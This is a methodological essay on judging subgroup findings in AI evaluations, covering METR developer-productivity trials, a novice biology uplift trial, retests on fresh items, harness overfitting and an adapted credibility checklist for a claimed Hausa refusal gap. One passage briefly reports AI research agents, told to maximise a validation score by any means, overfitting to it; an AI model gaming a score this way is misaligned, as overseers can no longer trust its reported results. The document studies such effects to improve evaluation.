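METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their own open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with models from early 2025.

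The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The comparison between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without it was built into the trial's design, since developers defined the tasks before each task was randomly assigned. The search for explanations came later, because the slowdown with AI was surprising. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors and found evidence that 5 contributed to the slowdown and that 6 did not, while the other 10 were unclear. They describe all 21 as plausible a priori, but an analysis of a plausible factor can still be post hoc. They also warn that the sample is too small to support multiple subgroup comparisons.

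To compare subgroups, they used an interaction model:

log *T* = α + β₁AI + β₂*X* + β₃(AI × *X*) + δ log *F*

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, *X* indicates subgroup membership, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect of AI is exp(β₁) − 1 outside the subgroup and exp(β₁ + β₃) − 1 inside it, so a claim that the effect differs between the two groups is a claim about β₃.

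One such claim is that AI slowed developers more on familiar kinds of task. Developers rated their familiarity before the coin flip, so AI could not have influenced the ratings, and the same person could contribute both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But the researchers collected ratings only in the second half of the study, and they chose the cut-off between high and low familiarity to make the groups roughly equal. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate, and the claim is reasonable to test in another trial.

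Claims about kinds of developer are much weaker, because they rest on 16 people, however many tasks those people completed. A quarter of the developers appeared to be faster with AI, but chance could explain this. If the tasks were evenly spread, each developer did about 15, and an individual estimate has about four times the standard error of the overall one. With errors that large, about 29% of the developers would appear to be faster with AI even if it slowed every one of them by exactly 19%.

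### The developer with 50 hours of practice

The subgroup claim that drew the most attention was that developers with enough Cursor experience benefit from AI. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before the trial about as much as those who had not, and that leaving out each developer's first few AI tasks made little difference. When they grouped tasks by the developer's total hours of Cursor use, they saw no clear trend up to 50 hours, but above 50 hours tasks took about 25% less time with AI.

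Only one developer was in that last group. If AI had slowed everyone equally, about one developer in 16 would appear to be at least 25% faster by chance.

After publication, a second developer corrected their reported prior experience to more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down. The researchers explain in a footnote that adding this developer's tasks to the group with more than 100 hours changes the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero. They left the original chart unchanged to keep the method consistent across developers.

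Readers had already found the original result persuasive. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reported that the one experienced developer was 38% faster, but cautioned that a sample of one is not very representative. Willison (2025) suggested that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools. He added that long experience with AI might make people slower without it, which would raise the measured benefit even if AI helped no more than before. Willison agreed that single-factor explanations were shallow, but said he favoured another one, the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

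The trial supports the claim that early-2025 tools slowed these developers on their own projects. It doesn't show whether much more practice would have removed the slowdown.

### The follow-up and its missing developers

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

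Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that the follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure describes only 10 of the 57 developers, and its interval includes zero. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives an overall reduction of about 6%.

The returning developers did not clearly benefit more than the new ones either. On the log scale, the two estimates are −0.20 and −0.04, with standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.06. The difference is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.16, so z = 1.0 and p = 0.32.

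Comparing the returning developers with the first trial gives a stronger result. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. But the first estimate covers all 16 original developers, and the second covers only the 10 who returned. A fair comparison would use those 10 developers' results from the first trial.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and some who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their time.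 METR thinks the missing developers and tasks probably make its estimates of the speedup too low. It also thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the data as very weak evidence of how much.

This kind of selection can also reverse a subgroup difference. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on some tasks and 10% on the rest. Half of heavy AI users' tasks are the high-saving kind, so their average saving is 30%. For light users the share is a quarter, so their average is 20%. If heavy users keep all their high-saving tasks out of the trial and light users keep none out, the trial will measure savings of 10% for heavy users and 20% for light users. Randomising the remaining tasks can't fix this, because the missing tasks were never randomised.

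Surveys avoid that problem, but differences between their subgroups can have several explanations. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and those who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains in the value of their work. Heavy use may increase the gains, or people who gain more may choose to use AI more. The groups may also differ only in what they believe, since developers in the first trial believed that AI had sped them up when the measurements didn't show this. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about this earlier gap between belief and measurement, but it also suggests that they may have overreacted to it or do different work.

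### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind a trial of novices explains that nobody knew whether such scores meant that AI could help a novice do laboratory work that was otherwise out of reach. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

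The researchers registered the main outcome before participants started. They registered the detailed analysis plan during the trial, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

| Analysis | When researchers chose it | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks (main outcome) | Before the trial | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
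| Cell culture, all participants | Before unblinding | 68.8% against 55.3%; p = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants with high attendance | Before unblinding | 79.7% against 62.5%; p = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, pooling all five | After the results | Ratio 1.42, 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The main outcome is based on four successes with AI and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a ratio of 2.15, and the interval for the ratio does not exclude an effect that large. The result is more informative in percentage points, because a gain of more than about 7 points is unlikely and the planned gain was almost 22. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair for the percentage-point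 gain on these tasks, but not for the ratio.

The cell culture result among regular attenders needs more caution. Attendance happens after people receive access to AI, so AI could affect who stays in this subgroup, although in this trial equal numbers qualified from each arm. The p-value is also one-sided and comes from one of four tasks that the researchers tested individually without correcting for multiple comparisons. They argue that each task is a separate skill, but a reader who picks out the one significant task still needs a correction.

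The pooled analysis partially pools results across tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. Hong and colleagues chose it after the results were in because so few people completed the harder tasks. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI increases success on a typical task of this kind. They use the upper end of the interval to argue that an average effect above about 2.6-fold is unlikely. The estimate is a sensible summary of weak evidence, but it depends on treating the five tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, and its interval includes the possibility that AI reduces success. A reader can reasonably say that the trial points to a modest benefit, but not that AI made novices 1.4 times as successful.

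In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell within a narrower range after they learned the trial's results. But they also saw each other's estimates when they learned the results, so the trial may not have caused the convergence.

Hong and colleagues correctly used interaction tests to check whether the effect of AI assistance differed between subgroups of people. They ran these tests only on the cell culture task because the other tasks had too few successes. The effect did not differ significantly by nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90), biology experience (p = 0.27) or previous AI use (p = 0.12). They had planned these three tests before unblinding and later added one for participants' use of YouTube (p = 0.38).

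The odds ratios linking higher reasoning scores to success were almost the same without AI (1.95, p = 0.020) and with it (1.84, p = 0.075). Because only the first was statistically significant, someone comparing just the p-values might have wrongly concluded that AI makes reasoning ability matter less.

These tests also can't show that AI helped everyone equally. If the sample were split into equal halves, their gains would have to differ by about 44 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

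### How trials create and hide differences

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed described several problems that larger samples would not solve. One is that people vary in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. An expert at an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. If scientists in a trial have used AI more than other participants, a difference in AI skill can look like an effect of scientific training. Training everybody first, as the biology trial did for four hours, reduces this problem but may hide differences that exist outside the trial. Practitioners also suggested measuring AI skill at recruitment and balancing it between groups. Measuring it beforehand matters because how much people use AI during a trial may depend on how well the work is going.

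AI models can also change during a study. One practitioner saw what was nominally the same model begin to refuse more requests. If everyone's model changes at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Subgroup comparisons can still mislead if the groups take part at different times. If researchers recruit students in spring and professionals, who are harder to find, in autumn, a larger gain among professionals might come from a better model. Task comparisons have the same weakness. In the biology trial, the researchers released the RNA task more than halfway through, and participants gained access to GPT-5 soon afterwards, so they had better models for a larger share of their time on that task than on the others.

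Control groups that use AI anyway can create or hide differences too. If a share *c* of the control group uses AI and gets its full benefit, the measured gain is

measured gain = (1 − *c*) × true gain.

Suppose AI raises success by 20 points for both students and professionals, but 10% of the students and 50% of the professionals in the control group secretly use it. The measured gains will be 18 points for students and 10 for professionals, so the trial will appear to show that AI helps students more. If professionals really gained 36 points, both measured gains would be 18 points, hiding the real difference between the groups.

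Practitioners suggested blocking websites, monitoring use and letting participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Some would also remove rule-breakers from the data, but that makes the control group a selected sample, since people who struggle may be more likely to cheat. Researchers can report results with and without the rule-breakers, as Hong and colleagues did for four control participants who admitted occasional AI use. Their conclusions did not change.

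### Whether the most skilled few matter more

Seven of the 16 studies that practitioners discussed concerned worst-case misuse. Researchers cannot recruit the people who matter most in those studies, such as terrorists, so they use students or professionals. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions in this area often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. Hong and colleagues caution against using their average as an estimate of worst-case risk.

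The statistical case for this concern is strong. Suppose 1% of novices are unusually good at using AI, and AI raises their chance of success from 5% to 50% but has no effect on anyone else's. The average gain across all novices is then less than half a percentage point. A group of 77 novices has a 46% chance of including none of these people, so even a flawless trial could miss them. Skills also spread, so in a few years many people may be able to do what only the best users can do now.

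The most skilled people do not necessarily gain the most from AI. Someone who can already do the work may need no help, and the greatest gains may go to people just below that level. In the biology trial, four people completed all the core tasks with AI and five did so without it, so the four successes are not evidence that AI made a small group dangerous. Choosing the best performers after seeing the results cannot show whether AI helped them, because they might have succeeded without it.

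The number of successes AI adds also depends on how many people are in each subgroup. AI would add ten successes by raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for 10,000 novices, or from 10% to 30% for 50 trained people. No realistic trial could detect the first gain, and detecting the second would take about 120 participants, more than twice the number of trained people in the example.

The argument that a skilled minority matters most is a reason to recruit skilled people, but it doesn't make a striking result from a few of them trustworthy. It also doesn't justify dismissing every reassuring trial, because someone could say of any trial that the few dangerous people were absent. Researchers who accept the argument can define the minority before the trial, recruit as many such people as possible and give each of them several tasks with and without AI. If they have few participants,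 they should also report the largest gain that their data can't rule out.

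## Checking a post hoc finding on new data

Repeating the biology trial would mean recruiting another 153 people for eight weeks. Most AI evaluations are far easier to repeat. Medical researchers may wait years for another trial to check a surprising subgroup result, but an evaluator who notices that a model looks weak in Bengali can often write new questions and run them as a prespecified test within days.

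### What each kind of repetition tests

Rerunning a model on the same questions checks for error from the model's own randomness, but not from the choice of questions. Suppose bad luck has made a subject score 12 points too low, and the choice of questions accounts for five-eighths of the variance, as in the earlier 50-question example. A rerun on the same questions should still be about 7.5 points too low, and further reruns would make the false weakness look more certain.

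New items test whether the finding extends beyond the benchmark. In *Bad Genius* (2026), an automated search tried nine harnesses, meaning the prompts and code around a model, and picked the one that did best on 30 questions. The chosen harness scored 84.4%, against 81.1% for the starting harness. On new questions, it scored 9.8 points below the raw harness, with an interval from 2.7 to 16.9 points below. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that in 14 of 16 settings, harnesses chosen on validation items gained less on held-out items than the search had indicated.

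Repeating an evaluation on new models helps show whether a finding is general or specific to one system, and having a new team run it helps show whether the finding depends on the set-up. The research institute Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, where the reported score was 65%. It attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because benchmark administrators often don't report their prompts or sampling settings. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one model's score on the same test ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. For AI agents, even the hardware and network can affect scores. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect formally. In a later comparison,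 however, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores for top models and those the developers reported.

A new team that borrows the original team's software may repeat its mistakes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* began with an improvement that held up on a second set of items. An audit then found that the gain came from answers the scorer previously could not read, and that the software had been sending the model the reference answers. The researchers later planted defects in their software and repeated each test on other items. The distortion reappeared in 9 of 20 cases, although in 7 of those 9 the defect's design largely determined the size of the distortion.

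### Running the retest

A retest for a subgroup finding has five steps.

1. Write down the claim, its direction and the statistical test. For example, "Model A answers more Bengali legal questions correctly than model B."
2. Draw fresh items by the original rule, with the same sources, translators and filters. Run both models on them, so that an unusually hard batch affects both. Items held back under the three-way split will do if nobody has looked at the results on them.
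3. Fix the number of items and the treatment of refusals and broken answers.
4. Run the test once. Evaluators who retest a false finding five times have a 12% chance of at least one significant result in the predicted direction.
5. Report the result whatever it is, with an estimate from the new data alone. The original result attracted attention because it was extreme, so including it would bias the estimate.

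Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, similarly retested one of their own exploratory findings on new data. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small set of items. In three exploratory runs on a set of banking queries, this process seemed to make the instructions worse. In eight preregistered runs with new held-out items, the average loss was 0.6 points (standard error 0.7), and only four runs lost accuracy. They reported that the loss had not replicated. In another experiment, they added four runs after seeing an unclear result from the four they had planned, and labelled the combined result exploratory.

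### How many new items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same items. It simplifies to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The constants give an 80% chance of detection with a two-sided 5% test. If δ is 10 points and σ is 0.5, then *n* = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. A σ of 0.5 means that one model is right and the other wrong on about 26% of items. All 196 items must belong to the subgroup.

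Those 196 items test whether model A leads in Bengali. Testing whether its lead is larger in Bengali than in English, which is an interaction, requires twice as many items in each language.

| True difference | Items to detect a lead in one subgroup | Items in each subgroup to detect a difference between two leads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 | 98 |
| 10 points | 196 | 392 |
| 7 points | 400 | 800 |
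| 5 points | 784 | 1,568 |

Because of regression to the mean, evaluators should not base the size of a retest on the difference they first saw. If model A led by 15 points in the first test but its true lead is 7, a retest designed to detect a 15-point lead would have only 88 items and about a one-in-four chance of detecting the true lead. It is safer to base the size on the pooled estimate or the smallest difference that matters.

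When new items are scarce, collecting several answers to each item can replace some of them. Suppose that, of the variance of 0.25, 0.10 comes from differences between items and 0.15 from variation in the models' answers to the same item. Ten answers per item from each model would reduce the number of items required from 196 to 91, but no number of repeats would bring it below 79. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which averaging repeated answers lowers the difference needed for significance from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

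Many existing tests are too small even to compare overall scores reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on a public leaderboard did not meet the same standard of 80% power at the 5% level. A non-significant retest therefore often leaves the original claim unresolved.

### Preregistering for the next model

Evaluators can also fix their analysis now and run it on a future model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes this for researchers who use language models to label data and might otherwise adjust the prompt until they get the answer they want. These researchers would develop the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models count, and run it on the first eligible release.

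To test the idea, the researchers chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews as written by humans or AI, though all the reviews were from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models, varying the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per request. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

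They registered the plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the release of Grok 4.20, the confirmatory model. Five later models served as exploratory follow-ups. Seven configurations had hacked the model released just before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Across all the models, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task failed to carry over to the next release.

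Those failure rates, both close to 73%, look less impressive beside the rate at which configurations succeeded in general. The paper's full results allow that comparison:

| Task | Usable results that counted as hacks | Hacks that worked again on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the diary task, a configuration that had just succeeded was hardly more likely than any other to succeed on the next model. If answers were coin flips, 31% of configurations would score at least 53 out of 100, so many of these successes were probably luck. In the review task, a successful configuration was about twice as likely as average to work again, which suggests that some prompts introduce a real bias that new models share. Preregistration for the next model therefore seems better at catching flukes than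 biased prompts, though the estimate for the review task rests on only six cases.

Committing in advance also matters more than using a new model. Five configurations hacked Grok 4.20, and only one of them had hacked its predecessor. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 without registering anything could have searched the new results for another post hoc finding.

The protocol did not noticeably hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create effects of known size, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a second test on the same model did. The median wait for a new release was about 10 days. The evidence is limited to two yes-or-no tasks of 100 items each and four providers, and it uses fixed thresholds instead of significance tests.

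Testing a model's successor is a poor way to check a post hoc finding about the original model. If the original seemed weak in Bengali and the successor handles it well, the developer may have fixed a real weakness. Evaluators who want to know about the original model need to run it on the new items too.

### Results without a verdict

The harness studies show how a plan can classify comparisons before there are any results. The researchers froze the third study's plan on October 26, 2026. The plan labeled 20 of the 40 endpoints (planned comparisons) confirmatory, 10 descriptive and 10 exploratory.

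The researchers tested whether an automatically searched harness did better than always giving the most common answer. This is a demanding test only if the model does no better than that constant answer to begin with, so they first screened each model on 200 questions. On a test of sentiment in financial news, neither model beat the constant answer in the screen, so those endpoints became confirmatory. Both models already beat it on a reading test, so the same endpoints became descriptive there. Some comparisons on MMLU-Pro were also descriptive because their results were already known from earlier studies.

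The 10 exploratory endpoints came from Autocast, a set of forecasting questions. The plan required at least 1,000 test questions, and Autocast had 977. Another 23 questions would have narrowed the intervals by only about 1%, but the researchers followed the plan and published Autocast's results with unadjusted intervals and no verdict.

On the financial test, all four searched harnesses beat the constant answer by 14 to 20 points on both the replication items and the final test items. On Autocast, the harnesses beat the ordinary settings by 7 to 19 points, but they answered "no" at least 93% of the time and scored within 0.7 points of a system that always does. Readers still learn this from the result, and because it is labeled exploratory, they know to test it on other forecasting questions before relying on it.

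Five of the 12 claims in the fourth study met their criteria, but the study's strict rule on deviations then made them all descriptive. The deviation was in when the researchers committed fingerprints of the prompts, and correcting the labels changed none of the numbers.

### Leaked items and overused test sets

New test items don't help check a finding if the model has already seen them. Leaked items can also create subgroup differences, because leaks rarely affect every subgroup equally. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in both English and Bengali, but a fifth of the English answers have leaked into its training data. If it gets all of those right, its English score rises to 76%, and it appears 6 points weaker in Bengali.

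Keeping items private reduces this risk. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, starting with tasks on quantum dots, genomics and video. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting a model's results there to carry over to new data and tasks, so evaluators still need new items even when existing ones are secret. When a leak affects only a few known items, evaluators can exclude them and check whether restoring them changes the result. The harness researchers did this with seven items whose answers could be recovered because of a mistaken upload.

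A private test set also loses its independence if evaluators keep consulting it. Each time they keep a change because it raised the score, some of the increase is due to chance. In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, the final score on the reused items exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the reused set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

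In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an optimiser accepted one of 20 edits because it raised the score on the selection items from 62.0 to 77.6. On held-out items, the score fell by 3.2 points. Another gain of 6.0 points in the same study was larger than chance would usually produce, and 4.4 points of it remained on held-out items.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give two reasons to worry less about overfitting. They note that gains on heavily reused benchmarks have mostly carried over to new test sets, and argue that successful methods can usually be described in a few words, which leaves little room to encode quirks of the test items. Overfitting did appear when they gave AI research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In that experiment, the validation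 result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

The two sets of results are compatible because Bertran and colleagues mostly used validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 items, while Hu and Tang's were smaller. Subgroups are usually closer in size to Hu and Tang's sets. Bertran and colleagues also tested a remedy, telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the best so far, but it too is less reliable on small sets. With 5,000 items and up to 50 attempts, the remedy guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of the truth at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh. With 200 items, those margins would be five times as wide. For a small subgroup, evaluators should log every use of the held-out items and replace them once they have influenced a decision.

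### When no retest is possible

Companies withdraw old models, which can leave evaluators unable to collect new answers from them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by retesting before they publish and by keeping copies of models whose weights are public. Saved outputs let others rescore the original answers, but not test the finding on new items. A registered plan can state what evaluators will do if a model is withdrawn, such as testing a named successor and narrowing the claim to that model.

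Some retests are too expensive to run, such as long trials with human participants. Evaluators can then look for existing data that played no part in the finding, and write down their prediction before looking at the results. For a finding about Bengali questions, this could be another benchmark that includes them. If no such data exist, the finding stays exploratory. Evaluators should report the number of comparisons, the item-level results and the pooled estimate, and describe what data would settle the question.

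An unconfirmed finding can still justify action when the action takes little effort and the possible harm is serious. For example, a developer can add Zulu examples to a safeguard's training data without first proving that the safeguard is weaker in Zulu than in English.

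## Rating the credibility of a subgroup finding

Many readers see a subgroup finding only in a finished report and can't rerun the model, so they have to judge from the report how likely the difference is to be real. Medical researchers have published criteria for such judgements since the early 1990s, and some sets of criteria produce a grade for that likelihood, called a credibility rating.

### Two medical checklists

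Sun, Briel and colleagues (2009), in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, listed eleven questions to ask about a claimed subgroup effect, seven from earlier guides and four new. A 2012 version has ten, which Martínez-Puig, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, sort into three groups:

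- Design: did the researchers record the characteristic before treatment, use it to balance the treatment groups, plan the analysis, and test only a few characteristics?
- Analysis: does an interaction test make chance unlikely, and does the result hold up alongside other interactions?
- Context: did the researchers predict the direction, and do biology, earlier studies and related outcomes all fit?

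The list has no score, so a reader who finds six of the ten satisfied has to decide what that is worth.

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, wanted more explicit criteria. ("Effect modification" is another name for an interaction.) They found 30 earlier sets of criteria, none of which had been tested with users before publication. A panel of 15 then reduced 36 candidate criteria to five core questions for a single trial and eight for a meta-analysis. The resulting instrument, ICEMAN, offers four possible answers to each question, two that lower credibility and two that raise it. The table condenses the trial version from the manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020).

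| Question | Definitely lowers | Probably lowers, or unclear | Probably raises | Definitely raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | Post hoc, or the opposite of the prediction | Vague, or no direction given | Clearly stated, but no earlier protocol | Stated in an earlier protocol |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | It points the other way | Little or none | Some, such as a non-significant result in an earlier trial | Strong, such as a significant result in a related trial |
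| What is the p-value of the interaction test? | Above 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05, or no test | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| How many factors did they test? | More than about 10, uncorrected | 4 to 10, uncorrected, or number not given | 3 or fewer, no protocol | 3 or fewer with a protocol, or corrected |
| If the factor is continuous, how did they divide it? | At a point chosen from the results | At a point of unclear origin | At planned points | They used the full range |

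The reader then marks a point on a line that runs from very low to high credibility. The weakest answers limit how high the mark can go:

- If every answer lowers credibility, the rating is very low.
- Two answers of "definitely lowers" usually limit it to low.
- One "definitely lowers", or two "probably lowers", usually limit it to moderate.
- If no answer lowers credibility, the rating is very likely high.

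The four areas of the line correspond roughly to probabilities of below 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and above 75% that the difference is real, although the manual advises against publishing a percentage. The developers call the thresholds arbitrary, and the panel argued most about the p-value thresholds.

The manual's worked example is CRASH-2, a trial in injured patients of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. The drug cut the risk of death from bleeding by 32% when doctors gave it within an hour and by 21% between one and three hours, but seemed to raise the risk by 44% after that. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, the investigators said they had predicted the direction, and an analysis of time as a continuous factor gave a consistent result. But no earlier trial supported the finding. Schandelmaier and colleagues also answered the fourth question "definitely lowers" because the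 investigators had applied their planned factors to an outcome that was not in the plan. They rated the finding moderate, the highest rating the guidance usually allows with one such answer.

### The five questions in AI evaluation

ICEMAN's developers wrote it for medical trials. The AI versions of the questions below are an original adaptation, and nobody has tested them.

The question about direction needs the least change. An evaluator gets the top answer by naming a language in a dated plan and predicting weaker refusals in that language. Planning only to "look at language" earns little credit, because under the manual a prediction without a direction is hardly better than none. In the panel discussion *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Roes and Wittes, 2023), Roes, a biostatistician who also works on drug approvals for the EMA,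 likewise asks for a stated direction, since people can usually find a theory to explain either result.

In AI evaluation, prior evidence for a subgroup finding means results on earlier models. A finding that a model is weaker in one language gains some support if last year's model was also weaker in that language on different requests. But an earlier drug trial tested the same drug, whereas developers keep changing their models, so a new model may have lost an old weakness or developed one that earlier results don't show. Evaluators also reuse test items. If a bad translation makes one model look weak in Hausa, it will probably make the next model look weak too, so the second result adds almost no evidence.

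The thresholds for the interaction test also apply to AI evaluations, but meeting them means less on a large benchmark. ICEMAN does not consider the size of the difference. This omission matters little in trials, where most subgroups are too small for a trivial difference to reach significance. But on a benchmark with 20,000 items in each of two languages and a success rate near 90%, a difference of one percentage point has a p-value below 0.001. Evaluators should therefore report the size of the difference next to its credibility rating.

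For the fourth question, evaluators need to count every slice of the results that anybody looked at, including a filter someone clicked in a dashboard and a pattern someone noticed while reading transcripts, because any of these could have become the finding. Few evaluators keep such a record, so the right answer will often be "unclear". An example in the manual shows why the count matters. Investigators in a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries tested more than 20 factors and concluded that patients on low-dose aspirin benefited less. In a later trial that assigned the aspirin dose at random, the low-dose patients did better.

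ICEMAN also counts factors rather than subgroups, so a claim about the worst of 40 languages could pass as one test because language is a single factor. A reader should either count every language that could have been singled out or rely on a heterogeneity test across all of them.

Cut points in AI evaluation are usually the edges of bins for difficulty or task length. Suppose an agent's success rate falls steadily from 90% on ten-minute tasks to 30% on eight-hour tasks. An evaluator who tries several boundaries and reports that the agent "breaks down after two hours" has presented a gradual decline as a sudden one. A curve fitted across all task lengths would be more credible, and so would bins taken from an earlier evaluation. Difficulty bins have a further problem if evaluators define hard items as those the model got wrong, because the bins then depend on the results.

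ICEMAN fits worst where there is no randomised comparison. In a trial, random assignment should make treated and untreated patients within each subgroup alike. Uplift studies work the same way, and comparing two models on identical items gives an even closer match. But many benchmark findings are differences between subgroups in one model's scores, with no comparison within each subgroup to cancel out differences in item difficulty.

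The meta-analysis version of ICEMAN deals with a similar problem, where the subgroups being compared come from different trials. Across three trials of text messages reminding patients to take HIV drugs, messages that patients could answer worked better than one-way messages (p = 0.01). No trial had tested both kinds, so any other difference between the trials could explain the result. A benchmark that takes its Hausa questions from one source and its English questions from another has the same weakness, and a small p-value doesn't rule out other differences between the sources. Readers should give such a finding one "definitely lowers" rating before they start on the five questions.

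ICEMAN is also generally not meant for subgroups that form after treatment begins, such as short-stay patients in a trial where insulin itself shortened stays. This rules out most subgroups based on a model's behaviour, such as the runs left after dropping refusals.

### Rating a claim about one of 12 languages

Suppose a report claims that a model refuses harmful requests less often in Hausa. The evaluators took 2,400 harmful requests, assigned 200 at random to each of 12 languages and translated them. The model refused 180 of the 200 English requests (90%) and 161 of the 200 in Hausa (80.5%). In the other ten languages it refused between 86% and 92%. The evaluators had no written plan and noticed the gap when they sorted the results.

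The gap is 9.5 points, with a standard error of √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.805 × 0.195)/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. So z = 2.7, p = 0.007, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 16 points.

| Question | What the report contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | No plan, and the evaluators noticed the gap afterwards | Definitely lowers |
| Earlier evidence? | The previous model refused 220 of 250 other requests in English and 210 of 250 in Hausa (p = 0.20) | Probably raises |
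| Chance? | p = 0.007 | Probably raises |
| Number of tests? | 11 languages compared with English, plus breakdowns by type of harm, length and tone, with no correction | Definitely lowers |
| Cut points? | Language is not continuous | Not applicable |

Two answers definitely lower credibility, so the rating can usually be no higher than low. Correcting for just the 11 language comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.08. The rating is low rather than very low because the previous model's results point in the same direction as the finding.

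The rating in this example depends heavily on random assignment. If the Hausa requests had come from a separate dataset, they might have been milder, and a rating of very low would be fair. Translation could also have softened the requests, giving the model less reason to refuse them, so a Hausa speaker needs to check the wording whatever the rating.

Now suppose the evaluators write a plan that predicts weaker refusals in Hausa, then test 500 new requests in each language. The model refuses 450 in English (90%) and 415 in Hausa (83%), a difference with p = 0.001. The evaluators predicted the direction in a plan, made one comparison and have the first result as earlier evidence. No answer lowers the new finding's credibility, so it rates high, although the gap is now 7 points instead of 9.5.

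### What each rating allows a report to claim

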